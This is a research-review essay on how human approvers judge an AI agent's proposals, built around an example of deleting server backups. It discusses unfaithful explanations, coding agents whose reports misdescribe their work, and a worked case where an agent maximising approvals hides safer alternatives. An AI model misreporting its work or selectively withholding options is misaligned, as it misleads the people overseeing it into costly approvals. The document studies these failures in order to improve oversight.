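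### Whether the agent weighed the options it lists

An approver who reads "I rejected compression" will probably assume that the agent compared compression with deletion before choosing. The option could have reached the screen in other ways:

- The agent weighed compression while deciding, and the note reports that.
- The agent settled on deletion, and then thought of compression when it had to fill in a field for alternatives.
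- The agent picked an alternative that would make deletion look good, as a decoy does.

An option the agent thought of after making its choice can still be useful, because compression frees the same space wherever the idea came from. But it does not show that the agent compared its options carefully, and the agent will have written the reason for rejecting it to fit that choice. The origin of an alternative therefore matters much more to an approver who treats the list as a sign of effort than to one who examines the option itself.

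The wording of a model's reasons doesn't show where they came from. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) suggests a stricter comparison, against reasons from another model that was told only what the decision was. Those reasons may be just as plausible. If they are, plausibility doesn't show that the first model is describing how it decided.

A log of the agent's actions is better evidence. If the agent measured how much space compression would save before it proposed deletion, it considered compression at least that far. But an agent can see an option without weighing it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) examined cases in which agents came across a ready-made solution and didn't use it. The agents had generally carried on without registering the solution as relevant, rather than rejecting it. An agent asked later why it turned down such an option could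 easily give a reason, even though it never made that decision.

#### What models leave out of their accounts

Researchers often test a model's account of its reasoning by planting a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account should mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models. Depending on the model, between 40% and 90% of the accounts acknowledged the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025), whom Young cites, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

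Approvers usually see a short message, not the full reasoning trace. A keyword search, which is a crude measure, found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the admission, but they could also be leaving it out for brevity. Either way, approvers can miss the admission. For example, an agent that dismissed compression because the user seemed to favour deletion might report only that compression saves too little space.

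Even a full trace can describe deliberation that no longer affects the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answer while the model was still writing. On questions that mostly required recall, the probe could often identify the answer long before the written reasoning indicated it. On harder science questions, the probe's predictions matched the written reasoning more closely. Models changed course in writing almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in belief.

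An alternative that an agent pursued and then abandoned on a difficult task is better evidence that it weighed its options than a tidy list of rejected alternatives on an easy task. This is an inference from multiple-choice questions, but it suggests checking the log to see whether the agent changed direction.

#### The case for taking the reasons seriously

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do next. A model might decide that a patient probably has heart disease and explain why. Five other AI models then predicted its decision about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is

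gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of predictors' errors that the explanation removes. If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own decisions also helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones. This is good evidence that the explanations contain more than an outsider could invent from the decision alone.

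But 5–15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its stated reason was a preference against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An approver who relied on the stated reason would have wrongly expected it to let the car continue.

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations of yes-or-no decisions, not reasons for rejecting an option. There is also evidence that models describe rejected options unfairly. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models attribute more good features to the option they chose than to the one they rejected. On a scale where 0 means equal treatment, the gap in a memory test was 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini and between 0.06 and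 0.12 for three other models.

Prompting the models to think through the opposite case narrowed the gap for GPT-4o-mini but widened it for the other three. Further training on examples that treated chosen and rejected options alike brought the gap close to zero for all four. Newer models may behave differently, but developers shouldn't assume that telling a model to be fair to the alternatives will work.

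Coding agents' reports of finished work have related faults. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final reports with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, which is normal for a summary. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work it had done. Such a report could easily leave out an option the agent had tried and abandoned. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts 339 false or unsupported claims into four categories, including misattributed evidence and faulty technical explanations. Either could appear as a reason for rejecting an alternative.

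### True statements, chosen selectively

A list can also mislead when everything in it is true. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) analysed how a sender can influence a receiver who knows exactly how the sender decides what to reveal.

Suppose an agent proposes deleting 100 backups. Of these, 76 are redundant and people still need 24, and the agent can tell which are which. Deleting a redundant backup saves one hour and deleting a needed one loses 19, so the approver should again say yes only when at least 95% sure that the backup is redundant. For each backup, the agent can list a safer alternative, which alerts the approver to the risk, or only weak alternatives that make deletion look best.

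| When the agent lists the safer alternative | Deletions approved | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| For all 24 backups that people need | 76 | 76 |
| For 20 of those 24 | 80 | 0 |
| Never, and the approver knows this | 0 | 0 |
| Never, but the approver believes it always does when needed | 100 | −380 |

In the second row, the approver sees only weak alternatives in 80 cases. The backup is redundant in 76 of them, or 95%, so approving is only just reasonable. The 76 good approvals save 76 hours, but the four bad ones waste 19 hours each, also 76 in total. The approver knows the exact odds and still gains nothing over refusing every request. An agent trying to maximize approvals would choose this policy, because hiding the safer option even once more would push the approver's confidence below 95%.

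The second row applies only if the agent sticks to a policy that the approver knows. A developer's fixed rule for filling in the display comes close to meeting this condition. If the agent instead decides case by case what to list, the approver has to guess how it chose. The third row then describes suspicious approvers, who lose the 76 hours that full disclosure would have saved, and the last row describes trusting ones.

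Real agents may not try to maximise approvals, and they often won't know who needs a backup. But the calculation shows why approvers need to know how the agent selects the alternatives, as well as whether what it says about them is true. A developer could require the agent to always list the most easily reversed option that meets the request. Approvers could learn that rule, and an auditor could compare the lists with the logs.

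### A separate advocate for the alternative

If an agent can't be relied on to present the options it rejected fairly, a developer could have a second AI system argue for one of them. The closest evidence comes from research on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. In a consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time.

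The clearest advantage for debate comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Among judges who started with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. The two groups began with almost the same accuracy, so the 15-point difference afterwards is fairly convincing.

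The newest results are less clear than they first appear. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

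However, the debate group started 10 points lower, below the 50% that guessing would produce, so some of its improvement could be a return to that level. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which gives the 9-point difference in final accuracy a margin of error of about 15 points. The study supports the earlier finding but would be weak evidence by itself.

Debate may also help human approvers more than automated ones. Carro and colleagues tested AI models as judges without giving them a prior belief. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

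A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half of the time is a much worse adviser than most agents, so it is a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic comparison. Its 192 participants each received four difficult questions, on subjects such as medicine and contract law, and could discuss them with an AI model whose own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

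People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much accuracy improved. The model alone scored 75%. There was also no clear evidence that the arguments helped people distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People who had read them gave less accurate probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329. The arguments seem to have reduced deference in general, much like the two-sided display in the study by Palod and colleagues.

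In that experiment, the same model wrote both arguments and answered the questions, so the results don't show what an independent advocate would add. A second system with access to the same server could look for facts the agent had missed, such as a program that still reads the backup. Such facts would help approvers tell which deletions to refuse. Without them, an advocate for compression will argue just as hard when deletion is the right choice, which it nearly always will be if the agent recommending it is right 95% of the time.

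## What the agent's stated confidence adds

Considering the case against every proposal wastes effort when most proposals are sound. Approvers could save their attention for the proposals likely to be wrong if the agent stated lower confidence in them, but calibration alone does not ensure that it will.

### Calibration and discrimination

An advisor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the proposals it gives 90% confidence should be good. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures can't help anyone find the wrong answers.

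Suppose three agents each propose deleting the same 1,000 backups, 100 of which people still need. As before, a good deletion saves one hour and a bad one wastes 19. The approver takes the agent's confidence that a backup is redundant at face value, so they approve a deletion only when that confidence is above 95%.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Backups people still need | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
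| Constant | 90% for all 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Discriminating | 99% for 800, 54% for 200 | 8 of the 800, 92 of the 200 | 640 |
| Overconfident | 99% for 800, 97% for 200 | 8 of the 800, 92 of the 200 | −1,000 |

The first two agents are both calibrated, but the constant one gives the approver no reason to accept any deletion. The overconfident agent separates good deletions from bad ones just as well as the discriminating one. An approver who knew its record could treat 97% as a warning and save the same 640 hours. Approvers can therefore correct for poor calibration if they know about it, but no correction helps if the agent gives its good and bad proposals the same figure.

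Researchers often use the area under the curve, or AUC, to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues find that published values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

In that range, the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap a lot. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, it must also withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUC of 0.85, it must still withhold about 28% of them. An approver who refused every proposal below some confidence level would face the same trade-off.

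### How confidence is spread over the options

Showing confidence in the rejected alternatives as well as in the proposal shows the approver what to check. Suppose an agent is 51% confident that deleting a backup is the best option. The other 49% might all be on compressing the logs, or it might be split evenly among five alternatives. Deletion is equally likely to be the wrong choice in both cases, but the approver has one alternative to compare it with in the first case and five in the second.

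If the agent gives deletion 51% and compression 49%, the approver should look for whatever separates the two, such as whether compression would free enough space. Ruling out compression would settle the choice. If the 49% is instead split about evenly among five alternatives, ruling out one raises confidence in deletion only to about 57%. It makes more sense to check the deletion itself, for example by asking whether anyone still needs the backup. If someone does, five roughly equal options remain, and the approver should probably ask the agent to investigate further.

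Two options can also be close because they are almost equally good, and then choosing the wrong one does little harm. But the agent's confidence that an option is best doesn't measure how much harm that option would do if it weren't. When the agent's confidence is split 51 to 49, an approver should usually prefer compression, because it is easier to undo.

The figures also depend on what the list leaves out. If an agent gives its three options 80%, 15% and 5%, it has assigned no probability to an option it didn't think of. If there is a 20% chance that the best option is missing, the figures should be 64%, 12% and 4%. A line for "something else" would show that probability, though the agent may be poor at estimating it.

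### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

People who can't check advice often treat the advisor's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to evaluate two fictional financial advisors who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme estimates and was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor, and in two of them the advisors' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed.

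The preference can reverse once people see the advisor make a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In one of the tests, described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident. People found the confident witness more credible at first, but found the less confident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

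MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from two further experiments of this kind that people rely on confidence when they have nothing better, and override it when they learn how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy. This is encouraging for approvers, but they can learn this about an agent only if its mistakes are discovered. If nobody looks for a deleted backup until an audit a year later, the agent that stated 99% confidence will have kept its credibility through hundreds of other approvals.

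*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think more reflectively rate moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems to justify certainty. People also take variation in an advisor's confidence as a sign of expertise, so an advisor who is less confident on average can seem more expert if their confidence varies more. By the same logic, an agent whose stated confidence varied between 60% and 95% might earn trust even if the changes were unrelated to whether it was right.

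How an agent expresses uncertainty may affect whether it puts users off. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) examined how people judge advice about uncertain events, such as the results of games. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were unsure, but did not generally mark advice down for giving a probability or a range. These results come from human advisors, but they suggest that an agent might lose less trust by writing "there is an 80% chance that nobody needs this backup" than by writing "I'm not sure, but I think nobody needs it".

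### Knowing when to doubt, but not what to do instead

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early test of whether showing people an AI system's confidence improves their decisions. Seventy-two participants predicted whether individuals in a census earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, they made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half the participants saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

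Showing the AI's confidence scores made people's trust in the AI better match its confidence. When its confidence was above 80%, people who could see the scores chose its prediction more often than people who couldn't. Below 60%, they seemed to choose it slightly less often. People who couldn't see the scores trusted the AI about equally at every confidence level.

Seeing the AI's confidence score did not make people's final predictions more accurate. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. When a low score led someone to reject the AI's prediction, their own prediction was no better. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers.

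The researchers told some participants that they knew each person's marital status and the AI did not. This made no clear difference to trust or to overall accuracy. It was a weak test of private knowledge, since leaving out marital status lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. An approver who remembers that an auditor asked for the backup knows something far more useful. The study also had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so it could have missed a modest gain.

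*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people get little sense of a model's confidence from its ordinary explanations. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated how likely its answer was to be right. The last column converts the AUC into d′, again assuming normal curves.

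| Whose confidence | AUC | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| The models' own | 0.75–0.78 | 0.9–1.1 |
| People reading the models' explanations | 0.59–0.60 | 0.3–0.4 |

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People adjusted their estimates to the wording. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent that writes three paragraphs about why it rejected compression could likewise gain approval because its explanation is long.

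Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the ordinary explanations. But participants' own answers did not improve. Few participants knew the subjects, and they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

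Both experiments required people to give an answer, so doubting the AI helped only if they knew a better one. But an approver who doubts a deletion can refuse it, copy the backup elsewhere first or ask a colleague, without knowing the best way to free space. Confidence figures may therefore be more useful for approvals than these results suggest, particularly when a mistake would do much more harm than a refusal. None of the experiments on confidence described here used an agent's proposals, so this remains to be tested.

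### Whether the agent's figure means anything

In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities were fairly informative. But an agent usually states its confidence in text, which can differ considerably from its internal probabilities.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in scenarios where it should have been certain and others where it should have been uncertain. In the uncertain scenarios, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number from a scale. Numbers were the least reliable form of confidence in this test, although they are the easiest to compare with an approval threshold. Other models may behave differently.

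Part of the reason may be that choosing an answer makes a model more confident in it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of components inside language models. When the researchers substituted a different answer, these components responded to whichever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) states a similar finding in its title. If an agent reports 80% for deletion and 15% for compression, those numbers might therefore reflect how firmly it has settled on deletion.

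A developer could instead run the agent on the task many times and count how often it proposes each option. Yona and colleagues argue that a model's wording should reflect this kind of consistency, so that "I am confident" means it would probably give the same answer again. Matching wording to consistency is easier than knowing when an answer is wrong, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. An agent that never learns of the auditor's call, for example, may propose deletion in all 20 of its runs. Confidence can also be informative on some kinds of task but not others. Xu and colleagues found it uninformative on their questions about deceptive AI behaviour.

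Approvers often act on an agent's stated confidence. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual speakers saw AI answers to geography questions that few could answer from memory. They relied on confidently worded answers between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language. Giving reasons for the uncertainty may not change how people respond. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, whether or not it explained its uncertainty.

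### Learning to correct the figures

If people could learn how an agent's confidence relates to its accuracy, overconfidence would do less damage. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether they can, with 200 participants. On each of 50 trials, participants briefly saw moving dots, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They judged whether the claim was right and immediately found out if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

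| How the AI stated its confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Without a bias | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for confidence figures that were too high or too low, and ended up about as accurate as people who saw unbiased figures. Those who saw the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong claims at first, but only 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people who saw it never learned to use it well.

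Li and Steyvers model how people translate a stated confidence c into a belief v about how likely the AI is to be right:

log [v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log [c / (1 − c)]

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to its stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. Someone who took every confidence figure at face value would have b = 0 and w = 1. On average, participants started with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69. They therefore treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65% and one of 10% as about 29%, which means they trusted the AI too much when its stated confidence was low.

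The experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI was wrong half of the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in about nine minutes. If only 5% of an agent's proposals were bad, 50 prompts would include two or three bad ones, and the approver might never find out about them. The confidence figures were also so informative that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of the claims correctly. Most approvers probably won't learn to correct an agent's figures from experience, so a developer should check past proposals and display how often the agent was right at each level of confidence.

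### Lists built to contain the right answer

A system can also express uncertainty through the number of options it shows. A prediction set is a list built to contain the right answer a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The list gets longer as the system's uncertainty increases.

The usual way to build such a list is conformal prediction. It needs a model that gives every possible answer a probability, and a set of past cases with known answers. Suppose a developer has nine past tasks and wants lists that contain the right option at least 90% of the time.

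1. For each past task, look up the probability the model gave to the option that turned out to be right. Suppose these were 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 8%.
2. Subtract each from 100% to get a score for how badly the model missed. The scores run from 5% to 92%.
3. Multiply the number of past tasks plus one by the target rate, and round up. Here 10 × 0.9 = 9.
4. Take the score with that rank, counting from the smallest. The ninth is 92%.
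5. For a new task, list every option whose score would be no higher than this, meaning every option with a probability of at least 8%.

For a target of 80%, the developer would take the eighth score, 70%, and list options with a probability of at least 30%. The two rules give different lists for the cases discussed earlier:

| Model's probabilities | Options listed, 80% target | Options listed, 90% target |
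|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 1 | 2 |
| 51%, 49% | 2 | 2 |
| 51% and five at 9.8% | 1 | 6 |

The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the cut-off comes from how the model did on real past cases. But the new cases must resemble the past ones, and the target rate is an average over many cases. In the bottom row, for example, the 80% rule lists a single option that the model gives only a 51% chance. Nine past tasks are far too few in practice, since the actual rate could easily miss the target by ten points.

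### What happens when people use the lists

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested such lists with 450 people. Participants identified objects photographed from odd angles, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. One group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

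On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal lists than with three answers. On the emotion task, for instance, they scored 59.1% compared with 55.4%. The conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 options, and they helped most when they contained just one option, which is in effect a recommendation. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from removing alternatives when the model was confident. An agent that always shows two rejected alternatives would lose that benefit.

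Cresswell and colleagues did not test showing people one recommendation with a confidence figure. The model was correct about 67% of the time on emotions, so people with either list would have done better by accepting its top answer. They would also have done better this way on the names, but on the photographs people with lists beat the model.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it isn't clear how someone should use such a list, even in theory. A list containing deletion and compression could mean their probabilities are 51% and 49%, or 85% and 15%, and an approver weighing a 19-hour loss needs to know which. Showing the probabilities next to the options would fix this if the probabilities were reliable.

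People also seem to choose answers outside the list at the wrong times. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), 2,751 people sorted distorted images into 16 categories. Some had to choose from a model's list of categories, while others could also pick "Other" and give a different answer. Those limited to the list were more accurate across the range of list settings that worked reasonably well. Working alone, people were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the model.

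That is a good reason to take a well-tested list seriously, but not to force approvers to choose from an agent's list. Anyone who has to choose from a list will be wrong whenever it omits the right answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count how often this happens to people who would have been right on their own. They find that the settings that reduce this harm also give up some average accuracy. For an approver, the harm could be losing a backup that they would have known to keep.

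An agent's list of rejected alternatives looks like a prediction set, which contains the options a system can't rule out, but the agent's list contains options it says it has ruled out. A prediction set also gets longer when the system is less certain, whereas an agent may list two alternatives because the display has room for two. Nobody has measured how often the agent's list includes the best option.

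Building a real prediction set for an agent would be difficult. The image tasks had 16 or 20 possible answers, all known in advance, but there is no complete list of ways to free space on a server. The developer would also need past tasks whose best option is known, and would have to recalibrate when the agent or its work changed. A prediction set might be feasible for narrow, repeated decisions, such as which of four storage tiers a file belongs in.

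### When the AI gives no advice

An AI system can also abstain, or withhold its recommendation, when it is unsure. In the example of the 1,000 backups, the discriminating agent could propose the 800 deletions it is 99% sure of and leave the other 200 to the user. This would remove most of the bad proposals and give the approver fewer to read. It could also change how people treat the proposals that remain.

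Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) examined this second effect in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They analysed data from 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For one group, the AI said beforehand that it would advise when it judged its input beneficial, then withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions. The other group always received advice. The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

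| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two rows is statistically significant, but the fall among everyone else could be due to chance. Among the self-rated experts whose first answer was poor, the two groups had accepted advice at similar rates before the AI first abstained. Afterwards, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% in the group that always received advice, but held steady in the group whose AI sometimes abstained. Abstaining seems to have kept these people from losing interest in the advice, rather than made them more interested in it.

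Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because the experts found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so something else about the two conditions probably mattered more. In the two cases where the AI abstained for one group, it advised the other group to choose a different option, even when their first choice was already good. That could have annoyed people who felt they knew the subject, although the researchers found no sign that people whom the AI disagreed with more often accepted less advice later.

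All the AI's advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was never a mistake. If an agent sometimes proposes bad deletions, a more receptive approver might approve more of them. The AI also abstained at random, whereas an agent would ideally abstain when it was likely to be wrong. Approvers might then reasonably trust its remaining proposals more, but only if its confidence is accurate enough to identify the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

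## Why approvers may reject sound proposals

In the experiment on abstention, people who rated their own financial skills highly often rejected the AI's advice, even though all of it was sound. Psychologists call this general tendency to favor one's own opinion over advice more than the advice's accuracy warrants egocentric discounting. An approver who discounts an agent's proposals will refuse good ones and miss out on the work they would have saved.

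### How much people discount advice

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how people weighted advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They also formed a view of an advisor quickly, and an advisor could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. If the same holds for agents, an approver whose agent once deleted a backup that somebody needed could refuse many sound proposals afterwards.

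*Seeking advice* reports that the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgements is that they underweight other people's estimates. A meta-analysis of 129 samples, with 17,296 participants, found an average weight of advice of 0.39, somewhat above the usual figure of 0.3. The true average may be lower, because there were signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished. Researchers also usually count a move away from the advice as a weight of zero, which raises the average.

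Like a weight of 0.3, this costs little accuracy when judge and advisor are equally good, but much more when the advisor is better.

People's beliefs about the advisor best predicted how much weight they gave the advice. The weight averaged 0.48 when they had reason to expect high-quality advice and 0.32 when they expected low-quality advice. When they knew little about the advisor's quality, they gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain questions (0.55) than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture made no detectable difference. The meta-analysis provides less evidence on whether people respond to the actual accuracy of advice, because the researchers could determine it for only 35% of the measurements.

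### All or nothing

These averages combine different ways of using advice. In four experiments by Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2009), judges chose either their own estimate or the adviser's in nearly half of cases, averaged the two in about 20% and weighted them some other way in more than 30%, according to *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015). Himmelstein (2022) describes the usual result as three peaks, where people ignore the advice, adopt it or compromise. Across more than 100,000 judgements from 49 experiments, compromise was the most common response, but in some experiments people more often ignored the advice.

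An approver who can only say yes or no has to choose, and choosing makes misjudging one's own ability more harmful. Bednarik and Schultze provide formulas for this effect. The table shows how much of a judge's squared error each strategy removes if the judge thinks their own estimate is three times as precise, relative to the advisor's, as it really is. It assumes that errors are independent and unbiased.

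| Advisor's true precision | Average the two estimates | Weight them by believed precision | Choose the one believed better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the judge's | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Twice the judge's | 63% | 56% | 0% |
| Four times the judge's | 69% | 73% | 75% |

The judge who weights the estimates benefits from the advice in every row, but the judge who chooses one gains nothing until the advisor is more than three times as precise. By analogy, an approver who somewhat overrates their own judgement might refuse most of the proposals they disagree with, even when the agent is clearly better at the task. Letting approvers accept part of a proposal, such as archiving the backup for a month before deleting it, would restore some of the benefit of compromise.

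### Why people favour their own opinions

Ilan Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the advisor's. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2005), people who knew more about a subject discounted advice more, which fits this account because they had more reasons of their own. If this is right, agents that give their reasons should meet less resistance. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted more right answers when they saw arguments for them, but they may also have accepted more wrong ones.

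Overconfidence could produce the same pattern. Julia Minson, commenting on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, argues that people can underweight advice even when they don't have better access to their own reasons. In her research, making judgements in pairs increased people's confidence, and she attributes their treatment of advice to that increase.

*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) compared the two explanations and found that neither adequately accounts for the extra weight people give their own estimates. Participants usually averaged two other people's estimates, but when one of the estimates was their own, they often ignored the other person's, even though both groups received identical feedback on the accuracy of past judgements.

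A third possibility is that people anchor on their own estimate. If so, the bias should shrink when they have not committed to one, as is usual for approvers.

Discounting advice may also be a reasonable habit that looks foolish in laboratory tasks. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but that trusting too much outside the laboratory can have very serious consequences. The same caution could be right when an agent proposes a deletion and wasteful when it proposes a routine command.

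### Approvers with no first estimate

People can show the bias without stating an estimate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students to estimate the calories in various foods using other people's estimates. Some students knew which food they were judging, while others saw only a letter in place of its name and so had no basis for an opinion of their own.

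In the first study, the students who knew the food gave an estimate before seeing five others. In the second, they saw six estimates from other people without first giving their own, much as an approver sees a proposal without first making one.

| | Average error (calories) | Distance from the average of the six estimates | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: knew the food, estimated first | 76.2 | 53.8 | 56% |
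| Study 1: did not know the food | 66.0 | 37.9 | 47% |
| Study 2: knew the food, no first estimate | 76.0 | 69.4 | 56% |
| Study 2: did not know the food | 66.1 | 43.4 | 48% |

Knowing the food made people less accurate and more confident, whether or not they had stated an estimate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel take the second study as evidence against anchoring, because the students had no explicit figure to start from. But students who knew the food could have thought of a number without writing it down, so they may still have anchored on it.

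An approver who understands servers may likewise have a preferred way to free space before reading the proposal, and so discount the agent's choice. An approver who knows nothing about servers is more like the students who saw only a letter. But those students had six opinions to average, while this approver has one proposal and little to compare it with, so they are more likely to defer to the agent.

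In a third study, students first made an estimate without knowing the food, then learned its name and could revise. Their revised estimates were off by an average of 66.2 calories, compared with 78.2 for students who knew the food throughout. Delaying their own opinion helped people use good advice. This conflicts with the common recommendation, meant to prevent overreliance, that people make up their minds before seeing an AI system's answer. The better order for approvers depends on whether they reject too many proposals or accept too many.

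### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

People may resist a machine's advice more than a person's, or less. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it make errors, chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the person.

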